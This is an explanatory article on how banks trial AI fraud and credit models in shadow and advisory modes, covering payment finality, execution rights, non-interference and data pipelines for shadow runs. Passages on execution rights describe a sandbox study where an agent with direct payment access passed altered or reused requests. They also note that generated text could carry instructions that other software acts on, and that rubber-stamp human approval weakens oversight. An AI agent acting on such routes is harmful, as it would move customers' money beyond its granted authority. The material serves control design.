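# Shadow and advisory use of AI decision models in banks

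## How a bank decides, authorises and records

Shadow and advisory use are two ways for a bank to try an artificial intelligence (AI) model on live cases, such as payments that might be fraudulent or applications for credit. In shadow use, the bank stores the model's output where nobody deciding those cases will see it, while in advisory use it shows the output to the staff who decide. In both, the bank withholds the execution right, which is the power to release a payment, change an account or commit the bank without a further human decision. What this restriction means in practice depends on how banks handle decisions and money.

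### One outgoing payment

Suppose a company in New York asks its bank to wire $250,000 to a supplier it has never paid before. *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, lists the typical steps of a payment: initiation, authentication, authorisation, approval, clearing, receipt, settlement and reconciliation. Some payments skip steps, and the order varies.

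The company's instruction initiates the transfer. In law it is only a request, according to the official comment on the Uniform Commercial Code published by the D.C. Council (1992), and the bank may accept or reject it. The bank first authenticates the instruction, for instance by calling the company back on a number already on file. In the euro area, payment firms have also had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

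The bank then screens the payment by comparing the parties with sanctions lists and looking for signs of fraud. Examiners who follow the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a set of procedures from the US deposit insurer and bank supervisor, check whether a bank limits transfers by amount, time of day and destination country, takes extra steps with new beneficiaries, and uses tools that flag unusual activity. This payment raises an alert because the supplier is new and the sum is large.

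An alert alone does not determine what happens to a payment. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) treats an unusual transaction as a reason to start asking questions, after which someone must judge whether it is suspicious. Based on that judgement, the bank releases, holds or refuses the payment. In the United Kingdom a bank may hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. A hold is the mildest intervention, but the bank must still cover any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer.

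The bank also checks that the account has enough money or credit. The OCC calls this check "approval" and keeps "authorisation" for the customer's own instruction about amount, payee and timing. Bankers use "authorisation" more loosely, for the internal act that releases a payment. A bank that gave a model execution rights would be handing over this internal act. Often no person performs it today, because banks handle a large share of wholesale payments by straight-through processing, in which software carries a payment from start to finish with little or no manual work.

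Once the bank has cleared the payment for release, it posts a debit of $250,000 to the company's account in its core ledger, the authoritative record of its accounts and balances. It also sends the order to Fedwire, the large-value payment system run by the Federal Reserve Banks. Fedwire moves the money from the sending bank's account at the Federal Reserve to that of the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier. Posting, in the bank's own ledger, changes what it owes its customer, while settlement, in the Federal Reserve's books, discharges what it owes the supplier's bank. The bank then compares the records to check that they agree, a step called reconciliation.

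### When the payment can still be stopped

The payment is easy to stop until it is released. New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states enact, sets when this changes. The New York State Senate's *Acceptance of Payment Order* (2014) provides that the customer's bank accepts an order by executing it. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) lets the company cancel before then if its notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. If the company and the bank have agreed a security procedure, the cancellation must also pass it, unless the bank agrees to cancel anyway.

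After the bank executes the order, the company can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a payment system rule allows cancellation without the bank's agreement. The bank must also cancel the order it sent onward. Once the supplier's bank has accepted that order, it can be cancelled only if the payment was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid too much. The supplier's bank may then try to recover the money from the supplier under the law of mistake and restitution. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the company bears the losses and legal costs of an attempted cancellation, even if it fails.

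Fedwire leaves hardly any time to use these rights because settlement is immediate and final. CHIPS, a private system for large payments, settles net positions at the end of the day, but a bank cannot rescind a transfer after entering it. Payments on the RTP network, an instant-payment system, are also irrevocable. In the automated clearing house (ACH), which carries payroll and direct debits in files, the originating bank cannot recall a file, but the payer's bank can return a debit for reasons such as insufficient funds or fraud. Card customers can dispute a charge and get a chargeback.

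A bank can always correct its own ledger with an opposite entry. This restores the company's balance but does not recover money that another bank now holds. The practical safeguard against wrongly releasing a payment is therefore a check before the payment is executed. If the bank wrongly holds a payment, it can still release it late.

### A loan application

A loan follows a similar path, but the decision takes longer. The applicant supplies income and other details, the bank verifies them and obtains a credit history, and a model or a set of rules estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. An underwriter or an automated policy then approves the application, refuses it or asks for more information. At this point the bank can still change its mind without reversing a ledger entry. Once the agreement is signed, the bank is bound by it, subject to its terms. The bank then opens a loan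 account in the core ledger and sends the money. This disbursement is itself a payment, with the same problem of finality, and the bank now depends on the borrower to repay. A refusal may matter a great deal to the applicant, but it leads to no posting, so a review of the ledger alone will miss it.

### The core ledger and the systems around it

The ledger is part of the core banking system. McKinsey's *Core banking in the age of AI* describes that system as the bank's central software hub, which holds the records, processes transactions and manages accounts and loans. Dozens of other systems depend on it, including the mobile app, the fraud desk's screens and the software that assesses loans.

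Banks let those systems change the ledger only through controlled interfaces, which check the request and the requester's permissions before the core acts. A payment has to produce matching debits and credits, respect holds and limits, and leave a record of who requested it. If every application wrote directly to the ledger's database, each would have to repeat those checks correctly, and an auditor would have no single place to review them.

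Core banking systems commonly connect to other software in three ways. An application programming interface (API) accepts defined requests, such as "return this balance" or "post this transfer". An event feed reports things that have already happened, such as a loan being paid out or a card authorisation arriving. Older cores also exchange files in overnight batches. A program that only receives the event feed can read information but cannot post transactions, whereas an API may allow both, depending on the permissions granted.

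McKinsey cites a large bank whose old core system updated balances and risk figures only after an overnight run, which delayed fraud interventions by up to 24 hours. A model using that data would assess a payment against the previous day's balance. McKinsey, which advises banks on replacing their cores, wants models for real-time decisions to run "in-flow", inside the live transaction, and leaves "off-flow" work such as planning to batches. Its claims about the profits from doing so come from its own client work and deserve some caution. The distinction is still useful, though a model can run in-flow without affecting the result.

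### Three kinds of decision model

A decision model turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a proposed action. The oldest kind in banking is the statistical scorer, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Supervisors have dealt with scorers for decades. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew, among other documents, examination guidance on credit scoring from 1997.

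A bank still needs a rule to turn a score into a decision. Let *p* be the estimated probability of fraud, *L* the loss if the payment turns out to be fraudulent, and *c* the cost of holding it. If a hold would prevent the whole loss, a simple rule is to hold the payment when *p × L* is greater than *c*. Suppose the scorer gives the $250,000 wire a 2 per cent probability of fraud and holding it costs $300. The expected loss is $5,000, so the bank holds the wire. For a $10,000 payment with the same probability and holding cost, the expected loss is only $200, so the bank lets it through.

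A generative model produces new content, which in banks is mostly text. Given the alert, it might summarise the company's payment history or draft a note recommending a hold. The note may read well but contain a false statement, and a second run on the same case may produce different wording. Checking the note is harder than checking a score, because a reviewer has to compare each claim with the file, and there is no obvious way to calculate an error rate for a phrase like "moderately suspicious".

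An agentic system plans and carries out several steps through software tools. It might look up the supplier in a company register, compare the invoice with earlier ones, call the fraud scorer and prepare a hold request. If it has permission to submit that request, it could also place the hold. The system may use the same generative model that previously only drafted notes, but with a different set of tools. Permissions therefore matter at every step, not just at the end.

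### Separation of duties

Banks' standard safeguard against staff error and theft is separation of duties, which means that the person who proposes a payment may not approve it. For wires, the FDIC asks examiners to check that different people set access rights, originate payments and approve payments. Administrators, who create and delete users, should not be able to transact, because one of them could otherwise create a fake user and approve a payment under that name.

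Smaller controls also support the separation of duties. No one authorised to send wires should have two logins, because that person could both enter and approve a transfer. Staff have dollar limits on transactions. Reconciliation should use records from a different system, so that a false entry is not checked against itself. If a bank has too few employees to separate duties fully, examiners look for a substitute such as dual approval. Each user should have only the permissions the task needs, a principle known as least privilege.

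In straight-through processing there may be no clerks whose duties can be separated, so the separation has to apply to the people who configure the software. Someone who raises the limit on automatic release from $100,000 to $1 million in effect approves many future payments. The FDIC therefore has examiners check that changes to wire settings and security controls go through a formal change process.

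### Model risk management

Separation of duties guards against bad actors and slips, but is less effective against a model that repeats the same error across thousands of decisions. Banks address that risk through model risk management, which involves documenting, validating, monitoring and controlling models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may come from decisions that rely on their output. Its definition of "model" covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as "send every payment above $100,000 to a second approver". The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI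 from the guidance because these technologies are novel and changing fast, but they still expect a bank's own governance to determine suitable controls for them.

The scrutiny a model warrants depends on its complexity, assumptions and data, and on its materiality, meaning how much weight its output carries in business decisions and what purpose it serves. Even an accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it. For example, a fraud-scoring model built for small card purchases might work very well on those but poorly on a $250,000 wire transfer.

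A bank starts by writing down the model's purpose and adding the model to its inventory, which commonly covers models under development as well as those in use. Developers test the model, and validators then check whether its design and data make sense and compare its output with actual outcomes. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need forces a bank to start using a model earlier, the Federal Reserve recommends attention to the model's limitations and controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank continues to monitor the model afterwards because customers and fraudsters change their habits.

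Validation is useful only if the validators can reject a model. The agencies' term for this is "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The agencies put the quality of the review above the reviewers' position in the organisation. Internal auditors examine whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether people follow its policies, but they generally do not rebuild or revalidate the fraud scorer.

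### Rules and guidance

A regulator's publications differ in how they bind a bank. A statute or regulation creates legal duties and powers, while guidance explains how a supervisor interprets the law or what it considers sound practice. For example, the four-day maximum for British payment holds comes from regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024, and the FCA published guidance on applying them three weeks later. When some firms asked for changes that would let payment-initiation companies cancel orders, the FCA replied that it had no power to alter the cancellation provisions in the regulations.

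The American agencies state more bluntly that their 2026 model guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore breaks no rule merely by skipping a recommended validation step. If the unvalidated model then leads the bank to make unlawful credit decisions, however, the optional status of the guidance will not protect it.

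Payment systems add private rules, which members must accept to take part. Nacha, for example, administers the ACH network and enforces its operating rules. These rules can be strict, but they rank below statute. In New York, a payment system's rule has no effect where it conflicts with the statutory limits on cancelling an order that the beneficiary's bank has already accepted.

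## What shadow, advisory and execution rights mean

Before a bank tries a new fraud model on payments like the $250,000 wire, it must decide who will see the model's output and how that output can affect a payment. "Shadow" and "advisory" describe two such arrangements, but engineers and bankers use both words loosely.

### Silent shadow runs and advisory use

In a silent shadow run, the incumbent process (the rules, older model or staff already in charge) decides every live case without access to the new model's output. Suppose the existing rules release a wire transfer that the new model scores as likely fraud. The transfer still goes out, and the score stays in a log until someone compares it with the rules' decision.

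*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement for computer networks, where a trained program proposes actions and the controller in charge ignores them. It compares the proposed action with the one actually taken by subtracting the predicted cost of the action taken from that of the proposal. In the earlier example, the predicted cost was $5,000 for releasing the wire and $300 for holding it. The shadow model's proposal to hold therefore scores 300 − 5,000 = −4,700, and a negative score favours the proposal. Both costs are predictions, so the bank still has to find out whether the wire was fraudulent.

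Engineers usually define a shadow run by what users see. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of people who run machine learning models, describes a shadow stage in which a model makes live predictions that users don't see. On a shopping site the users are customers, but in a bank, fraud analysts act on scores that customers never see. A bank could therefore show the scores only to analysts and call this a shadow run, even though it is advisory use.

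Staff who do not decide the cases may read the log. One interviewee in the same study described using shadow results to convince product managers and business analysts that a new model was worth adopting. A small bank has to be more careful, because the same manager may read the log and work the alert queue. If some of the logged payments are still on hold, she could end up deciding them already knowing their scores. The bank can avoid this by hiding each score from her until the case is closed.

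In advisory use, the decision-maker may see the model's output as a number, a written recommendation, a summary of the file or a red flag on a screen. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. A credit agent that only summarises an applicant's file (assist) and one that proposes loan terms (recommend) are both advisory. A silent shadow run falls below all four levels because it does not help anyone with the case at hand.

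### Other ways to try a model

A backtest runs the model on old cases whose outcomes the bank already knows. It is quick, but it risks data leakage, where information from after the decision gets into the model's inputs. For example, the supplier's record might include a fraud marker that the bank added a month after the wire, and a model given that marker will look far better than it is.

A shadow run avoids this problem because the outcome does not exist yet. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports one in homelessness services. In September 2022, the researchers used their model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year, while the existing process still decided who received rental assistance. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and the researchers took this to confirm a hit rate of about one in five. The existing process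 had given rental assistance to only 12 of the 100.

A sandbox uses invented cases and money, so the tester can safely let the model make payments. In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) tested controls on 48 made-up cases. In 36 of them, something was wrong with the request, such as a substituted recipient or an expired mandate. A set-up that gave the agent direct access to payments let all 36 through. Ordinary checks in the software running the agent let 20 through, while a design that made a separate program authorise each action stopped all 36. All three set-ups accepted the eight legitimate requests. The experiment used no live language model, so it gives no estimate of how often a real agent would misbehave.

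Bankers often call the model in charge the "champion" and a model that might replace it the "challenger". The term "challenger" covers both a model that scores every case without affecting decisions, in a shadow run, and one that decides a random share of cases, in an A/B test. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, recommends A/B tests for measuring effects on the business, which a shadow run doesn't have.

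A canary release gives the new model a small share of real traffic and increases the share if the early results are good. According to the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), a shadow deployment usually comes first, and engineers may then switch the model on fully or run a canary release first. The small share limits how many customers a bad model can hurt, but it doesn't protect the customers within that share. If a bank handles a million payments a day, the model decides 10,000 of them in a 1 per cent canary release.

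*AI Trust OS* (2026) uses "shadow AI" for systems that run without the knowledge or formal approval of the people responsible for security, compliance and governance. This differs from a shadow run, in which the bank knows about the model and keeps its output away from decisions. Shadow AI may be shaping decisions without the bank knowing that the model is there. For example, an analyst who pastes an alert into a private chatbot account and follows the answer has started advisory use without permission. The two can also overlap. A developer might use a personal key to send live payment data to an outside model and only log the replies, which would not change the ledger but could expose customers' data.

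| Arrangement | Cases | Who or what acts on the output | Can it change a real case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past | Nobody | No |
| Sandbox | Invented | The test system | No |
| Silent shadow run | Live | Nobody | It should not |
| Advisory use | Live | Staff who decide | Yes, through the staff |
| A/B test of a deciding challenger | A random share of live cases | The bank's systems | Yes, within that share |
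| Canary release | A small, growing share of live cases | The bank's systems | Yes, within that share |

### Non-interference

Computer security has a precise definition of when one part of a system can affect another. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) treats a system as a machine that changes state when users give it commands and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

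To state this formally, let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let *w − G* be the same sequence after deleting every command from group *G*, and let *out(w, u)* be what user *u* sees after the sequence *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with group *H* if

*out(w, u) = out(w − G, u)* for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

One example concerns the commands that create, alter or delete a file. If these commands do not interfere with a certain reader, that reader finds the same information in the file however anyone uses the commands. For a bank, the file is the core ledger, and the decision model takes the place of the users issuing the commands. Non-interference then means that the ledger would be the same whatever the model's output.

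A simple way to apply this is to imagine shuffling the day's scores at random among the payments and ask whether any ledger entry would change. In a silent shadow run, none should change. The wire's score might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but the existing rules would release the wire either way and the bank would post the same debit. If an entry did change, some process would be reading scores it shouldn't, such as a nightly job that copies them into the fraud desk's database.

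Advisory use is supposed to fail this test. If the analyst sees the real score, she may hold the wire and call the company. If she sees a low random score instead, she may release the wire, and the ledger then records a $250,000 debit. If random scores never changed any outcome, the bank would be paying for advice that made no difference. "Advisory-only" means that a person makes the decision, not that the model has no effect. The size of the effect depends on how far staff defer to the model, which can be determined only from evidence about their behaviour.

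The formal definition also helps explain why people confuse the two claims. It involves deleting the model's commands and keeping everyone else's. If the analyst pressed "hold", her command remains after the model's score is deleted, so the ledger stays the same. An engineer who looks only at the software can truthfully report that the model does not interfere with the ledger. But the analyst may have pressed "hold" because of the score. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach also applies to systems that include both people and computers. Once the analyst counts as part of the system, a different score can lead to a different keystroke, and the engineer's claim no longer holds.

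Another of their policies suits advisory use better. It lets two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands. A bank could likewise require that the model affect the ledger only through the analyst's decision. Flight programs that share a computer pose a similar problem, because they routinely have to cooperate but must not disturb one another. *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) therefore models the absence of unintended interference instead of complete separation.

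The noise test needs a time limit, because non-interference can only sensibly cover the cases in a shadow run while the run lasts. The purpose of the run is to let the bank adopt the model if it does well, and an adopted model will change the ledger every day.

The test also misses any effect of simply running the model. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests using shadow deployment to check whether a model delays a web page and what harm the delay does. In a bank, a shadow model that shares a database with the payment system could slow it down enough for a wire to miss the day's cut-off. Shuffling the scores would not reveal this, because the model would still put the same load on the database. The bank would have to compare the system with the model switched on and off, which is also closer to the deletion in the original definition.

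Non-interference has to hold for every output the model could produce, but a test can try only some of them. Shuffling a model's scores, for example, produces only well-formed numbers, so it can't show what would happen if a generative model's text contained an instruction that another program would carry out. A log of one day's events can't prove non-interference either, because the claim compares what happened with what would have happened if the model's output had been different. A bank has to support the claim with repeated tests on a copy of the system and an argument from the system's design.

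### The two parts of an execution right

An execution right can cover postings, payments, holds, releases and other binding decisions. Its technical part is credentials that the bank's systems accept and a way to send those systems requests. The other part is authority delegated under the bank's own rules, such as permission to release domestic payments of up to $10,000, with a named person answerable for the results.

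A model can have the technical ability to act without the authority to do so. Suppose an engineer needs a shadow model to read account balances and, to save time, gives it an existing API key that can also post transfers. The model can now move money, though nobody at the bank has authorised it to. Gong and colleagues point out that ordinary access control checks whether a user may reach a resource, so an agent with a valid login may still propose a forbidden amount or recipient. They add that a blockchain, a shared ledger whose software can enforce conditions on a transaction, can enforce the authority an institution has granted but cannot make that authority legitimate.

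A model can also have authority without access. If a committee approves it to release small payments from 1 March but the technology department has not issued the credentials by then, the model cannot release any. A model can have an execution right without its own credentials if a bank orders its clerks to follow the model's recommendation every time. The policy takes the decision away from the clerks, and their logins give the model a route to the payment system, but a review of the model's permissions will find nothing wrong.

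*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes how a firm could keep evidence of an approval and of the authority behind it. In its imagined example, a wealth-management firm stores an AI system's proposal separately from the adviser's approval. The adviser signs the approval with her own digital key, which ties it to a particular login. The record also includes her regulatory credential and the version of the firm's advice rules in force at the time, which help show what authority she had. A regulator could check the record after she had left the firm.

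### Hard cases

A model that only changes the order in which analysts see alerts goes beyond shadow use, even if they never see its score and decide every alert they open, because they learn something from the order and act on it. The ranking can also do more than advise. Suppose the desk receives 500 alerts a day and can review 200 before the cut-off. If the bank releases the other 300 payments automatically, the model can release a payment by ranking it low. If the bank keeps them on hold, a low rank prolongs the hold. In both cases the model has an execution right over the payments that nobody reaches. If the analysts clear the whole queue in time, the ranking is advisory, though it may still affect when payments go out and how carefully a tired analyst looks at the last few.

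A model has an execution right if its recommendations take effect unless someone objects before a timeout. For example, a system might release a payment on the model's recommendation unless an analyst objects within ten minutes. The analyst has a veto, but the payment doesn't need the analyst's approval. Supervisors call this arrangement a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each action before it takes effect.

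The veto may also have little effect. If 60 recommendations arrive each hour and two analysts can each check 15, half take effect unexamined. In a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November 2026, the OCC warned that monitoring may be ineffective if it leaves too little time to intervene, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The bank can remove the execution right by ensuring that the model doesn't determine what happens to unanswered cases, for example by sending them all to a second analyst. Lengthening the timeout alone would leave the right in place.

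At Han's level of "act with approval", the model drafts a payment by filling in the payee, amount and account, and an employee approves it with one click. This is formally advisory use, because a person decides before the payment is posted. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports the OCC's view that a nominal approval amounting to little more than clicking a button will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight. A bank could test the approval by adding drafts with the wrong payee to the queue, with real payment switched off, and counting how many the employee rejects. If she approves nearly all of them, the model is in practice making the decision.

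Even a careful approval fails if the payment can change afterwards. A model that can change the payee after an employee approves a payment has an execution right that she never meant to give it. The design by Gong and colleagues addresses this by issuing a single-use authorisation for the exact payment details. In their made-up cases, it rejected all eight attempts to change the recipient or payment route and all four attempts to reuse an authorisation.

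The person who clicks to approve an action may also be the customer. Ryt Bank, a digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers type requests such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike". According to the bank's account in *Banking Done Right* (2025), its AI system assembles and checks the transfer, then executes it when the customer confirms. By confirming, the customer authorises the payment, but this does not involve a bank employee in the bank's decision to release the money.

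A model that closes money-laundering alerts may never change the ledger. If the payment has already gone out, closing the alert only ends the investigation. The noise test as stated above would then find no immediate difference, though the ledger may differ later if an account that investigators would have closed stays open. But closing the alert is still a decision not to pursue a possible crime. Han places closing or escalating an alert under "act with approval" and recommending an outcome one level lower. A model that closes alerts without anyone's approval is making binding decisions, so it has an execution right. The bank should apply the noise test to its case records as well as its ledger, because the ledger alone can miss closed alerts, just as it misses refused loans.

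A model that can place a hold but not release one has a narrower execution right, which is useful because staff can undo a mistaken hold more easily than a mistaken release. The OCC's framework reflects this difference by listing systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may get closer attention from examiners. But holds can still do damage. If random scores made the model hold half of a bank's 100,000 daily payments, 50,000 customers could be waiting for wages to arrive or house purchases to complete.

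The restriction's effect also depends on what else checks the payment. As long as the old fraud rules keep running, the model can only add holds to those the rules already place. If the bank retires the rules because the model seems to work better, any payment the model doesn't hold is released, even though the model's permissions haven't changed.

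## How a shadow model is run beside the core ledger

To run a model in shadow, a bank has to give it the same payments that the existing rule-based system is processing, at about the same time, and store its outputs where that system never reads them. Most of the difficulty is in the data, because a mistake in copying or timing can make a weak model look strong or a strong one look weak, and nobody can detect the mistake from the scores alone.

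### An invented bank

The example from here on is an invented bank that sends 100,000 payments a day, 50 of them fraudulent. Its existing fraud rules determine which payments are held. In a silent shadow run lasting 60 days, a new model scores the same payments and recommends 500 holds a day.

| Invented example | Per day | Over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing payments | 100,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 50 | 3,000 |
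| Holds the model recommends | 500 | 30,000 |

Even if the model caught every fraud, 450 of its 500 daily holds would fall on legitimate payments.

The invented bank in the example has five fraudulent transactions in 10,000, which is more than a real bank might expect. Monzo, a British digital bank, gives a rate of one in 10,000 in *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, and the simulated instant payments in *PixSim* (2026) have about half that rate. At Monzo's rate, the invented bank would see 600 frauds during the run instead of 3,000. The sixty-day run is also fairly short. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes scoring transactions beside the existing rules for three to six months.

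### Copying the payments

The bank can copy live data in three main ways. The first is a read replica, a second copy of a database that the database software keeps up to date and other programs can only read. Queries on the replica don't compete directly with the work of posting payments, but they return only the values at the moment of the query. If a balance changes three times between two queries, the second query returns only the last of the three new values.

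Change-data capture avoids this by reading the log where a database records its changes. Debezium, an open-source tool that does this, captures every change to a row in a PostgreSQL database. Most PostgreSQL servers don't keep their complete history in that log, so Debezium needs to start from a snapshot of the existing data.

In a message stream, applications publish an event whenever something happens, and several programs can receive each event. Oscilar, which sells risk software to banks, describes using API gateways or the streaming platform Kafka to copy live data for shadow runs.

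The right data source for a shadow model depends on when the bank makes its decision. A debit appears in a feed of core ledger changes only after the bank has posted it, which is too late for a fraud model. A refused payment may never appear in the ledger. The example bank therefore copies each customer's instruction as it enters the payment system, and uses the ledger feed only for background, such as balances and earlier payments.

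Copying data to a shadow system can disrupt production, although Oscilar claims that shadow mode carries "zero production risk". A PostgreSQL database keeps its log until the program reading the changes confirms that it has fetched them. The database keeps the log even while the reader is disconnected, according to AWS's *Why do I see high storage consumption on my source PostgreSQL database*. If the shadow system's reader crashes on a Friday night, the log on the live database can grow all weekend, and if the disk fills up, the database may stop accepting payments.

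The online retailer Zalando had a similar problem, though its reader had not crashed. Zalando's *Contributing to Debezium* (2025) describes databases with little activity where the reader's position did not advance, so the log grew until it filled the disk. The company called this its biggest operational problem in rolling out the system and fixed it in the software that connects to the database.

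A bank can also cap the size of the log, which PostgreSQL has allowed since version 13, as Morling explains in *Mastering Postgres Replication Slots*. Once the log exceeds the limit, which is 50 gigabytes in his example, the database discards the oldest part and the reader can't resume from where it stopped. The shadow system then usually needs a fresh snapshot, and its records will have a gap. That is a much smaller problem than stopping payments, provided the bank marks the gap and doesn't count those hours as time when the model recommended no holds.

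Some systems avoid copying by running the new logic inside the live engine. *Shadow deployment* (ezrules) documents a rule engine that passes the same incoming data through both the production rules and the shadow rules. *Shadow mode deployments* (nlathia, 2020) describes a component that does all its work, logs the decision and then returns a default value as if it were switched off. Running inside the live engine guarantees that both sets of rules start from the same data. But the shadow code also shares a machine with the live code, so a slow or faulty model could delay real payments, which makes the arrangement better suited to a simple rule than to a large language model.

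### Fixing what was available at the moment of decision

Suppose the bank releases a payment at 14:05. The customer had reported her phone stolen at 14:00, but the report was delayed in a queue and didn't reach the fraud system until 14:07. A shadow model that runs a few minutes late could use the report and recommend a hold. It would seem to have caught a fraud that the rules missed, although no model running at 14:05 could have had the report.

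Selecting events by when they happened won't solve this, because the report is timestamped 14:00. *USDB* (2026) describes the same problem in ByteDance's recommendation systems, where some viewing data arrives minutes or hours late. Its solution is to track which records were available when the model made its prediction. *SECUREVENT* (2026), on monitoring systems built around event streams, recommends recording both when an event happened and when the system processed it. With both times, the bank can exclude anything that arrived after 14:05.

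A simpler safeguard is to save every input value when the model uses it. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes recommendation systems that do this and need a lot of storage because each record repeats a user's long history. ByteDance saves only the latest actions and some timestamps, then rebuilds the rest from an archive. The example bank has less need to reduce storage, since the whole run needs only about 120 gigabytes if each snapshot takes 20 kilobytes.

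Events can also arrive twice or in the wrong order. Morling points out in *Can Debezium Lose Events* that Debezium may deliver duplicates, especially after its connector shuts down uncleanly. A duplicate could make the system count three payments to a supplier as four and raise the fraud score. If "account unfrozen" arrives before "account frozen", the shadow system may treat the account as frozen for the rest of the run. The system can use unique event identifiers to discard duplicates and sequence numbers to restore the order. *SECUREVENT* also recommends testing with delayed readers, unsynchronized clocks and changed data formats, which a test on tidy data would miss.

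A live shadow run rules out leakage only if the bank computes and stores each score at the time of the decision. If the bank scores the day's payments that night from an updated database, the scores can again include information from after the decision.

### Computing the inputs

Fraud models mostly use features, which are values calculated from raw events, such as the number of payments a company has made in the past 24 hours. Monzo calculates some features during the payment, such as those based on the payment reference. It prepares others shortly beforehand, such as the customer's spending that day, and updates slow-changing ones, such as a year's spending, in periodic batches.

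The shadow model should receive features as old as those it would get in live use. If the live system will use a yearly total calculated the night before, a freshly calculated total gives the shadow model an unfair advantage. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) notes that some staleness remains even when the bank selects events by the correct time and uses the same code in training and live use. *PixSim* builds in such a delay by giving its fraud scorer account information that is 12 hours old.

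Monzo's engineers can set a timeout after which its system returns whichever features it has loaded. A shadow system has no customer waiting, so it could wait for all the features, but its results would then overstate how well the model would perform live. It should apply the live timeout and record which values were missing.

Training-serving skew is a difference between the values a model receives in training and in live use. It often arises because one team writes a feature for historical data and another rewrites it for live payments. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a money-laundering detector for simulated euro payments that is designed to prevent this skew. The system defines each feature once and translates the definition into versions for historical, streaming and live data. Automated tests check that the historical and live versions give the same values.

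Another test looks for leakage by changing the future. For a payment *e* at time *t*, let *E* be all the events in the data and *f(e, E)* the value of a feature. The feature should satisfy

*f(e, E) = f(e, events in E before t)*.

The test replaces everything at or after *t* with different events and checks that no value calculated for an earlier time has changed. The tester doesn't have to guess how a leak might occur.

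Abolfadl's tests found three faults that had passed code review. One recorded a past payment for every account before it had made any. Another mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing payments, and the third treated events from the same millisecond as if they had happened earlier. Only the third is clearly a timing fault, though Abolfadl says all three would have inflated the model's measured performance. The data were simulated, but a bank could run the same tests on its own feature code.

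### Running the model and protecting the data

The bank runs the shadow model in a separate environment with its own computing capacity and output store. Network separation and permissions help keep the output away from the payment system. The bank also needs to control which models are in shadow and which are live. Monzo (2022) described a central registry that holds all its trained models and controls their status during validation. It used shadow mode "extensively" for this validation.

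The software can return a score before writing to the log, so that a slow disk doesn't hold up scoring. Abolfadl's system works this way. But a crash between the two steps loses the record. The example bank can detect this by comparing counts each day. If 100,000 payments went in and the log has 99,940 records, the bank needs to find the missing 60. They may not be a random sample, since unusual payments are more likely to crash the software.

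A separate environment can also put customers' data at risk. Data scientists often work on development platforms with weaker protection than the payment system, and a shadow run continuously sends those platforms names, account numbers and payment references. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets standards for how EU financial firms manage technology risk. According to the unofficial copy in Springlex's *Article 16 ICT systems acquisition, development, and maintenance* (2024), environments outside production may store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. Firms may make an exception for specific tests over a limited period, with internal approval and reporting.

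A 60-day feed of every customer's payments would be hard to present as a specific test. The bank could replace each account number with a consistent code, which would still show that two payments went to the same supplier. But names would remain in free-text payment references, and a model that compares the payee's name with an invoice can't work without the name. A bank testing that kind of model should protect the shadow environment as strictly as production.

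### What the decision log must hold

Months after the run, a validator may want to know why the model recommended holding a particular payment. To answer, the bank needs a record with at least these fields:

| Field | What the bank stores | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | A payment reference that works across systems | Linking the output to the real decision and outcome |
| Times | When each event happened and arrived, and when the model ran | Establishing which data were available |
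| Input snapshot | Every input value, with missing values marked | Rerunning the case and finding faulty data |
| Version | Model, prompt, settings, feature code and rule for recommending holds | Separating results from different set-ups |
| Output | The score and recommendation, or the full text | Preserving the result |
| Stated reasons | The explanation produced at the time | Checking it against the file |
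| Incumbent decision | Release, hold or refusal, with the time and the responsible rule or person | Comparing the two decisions |
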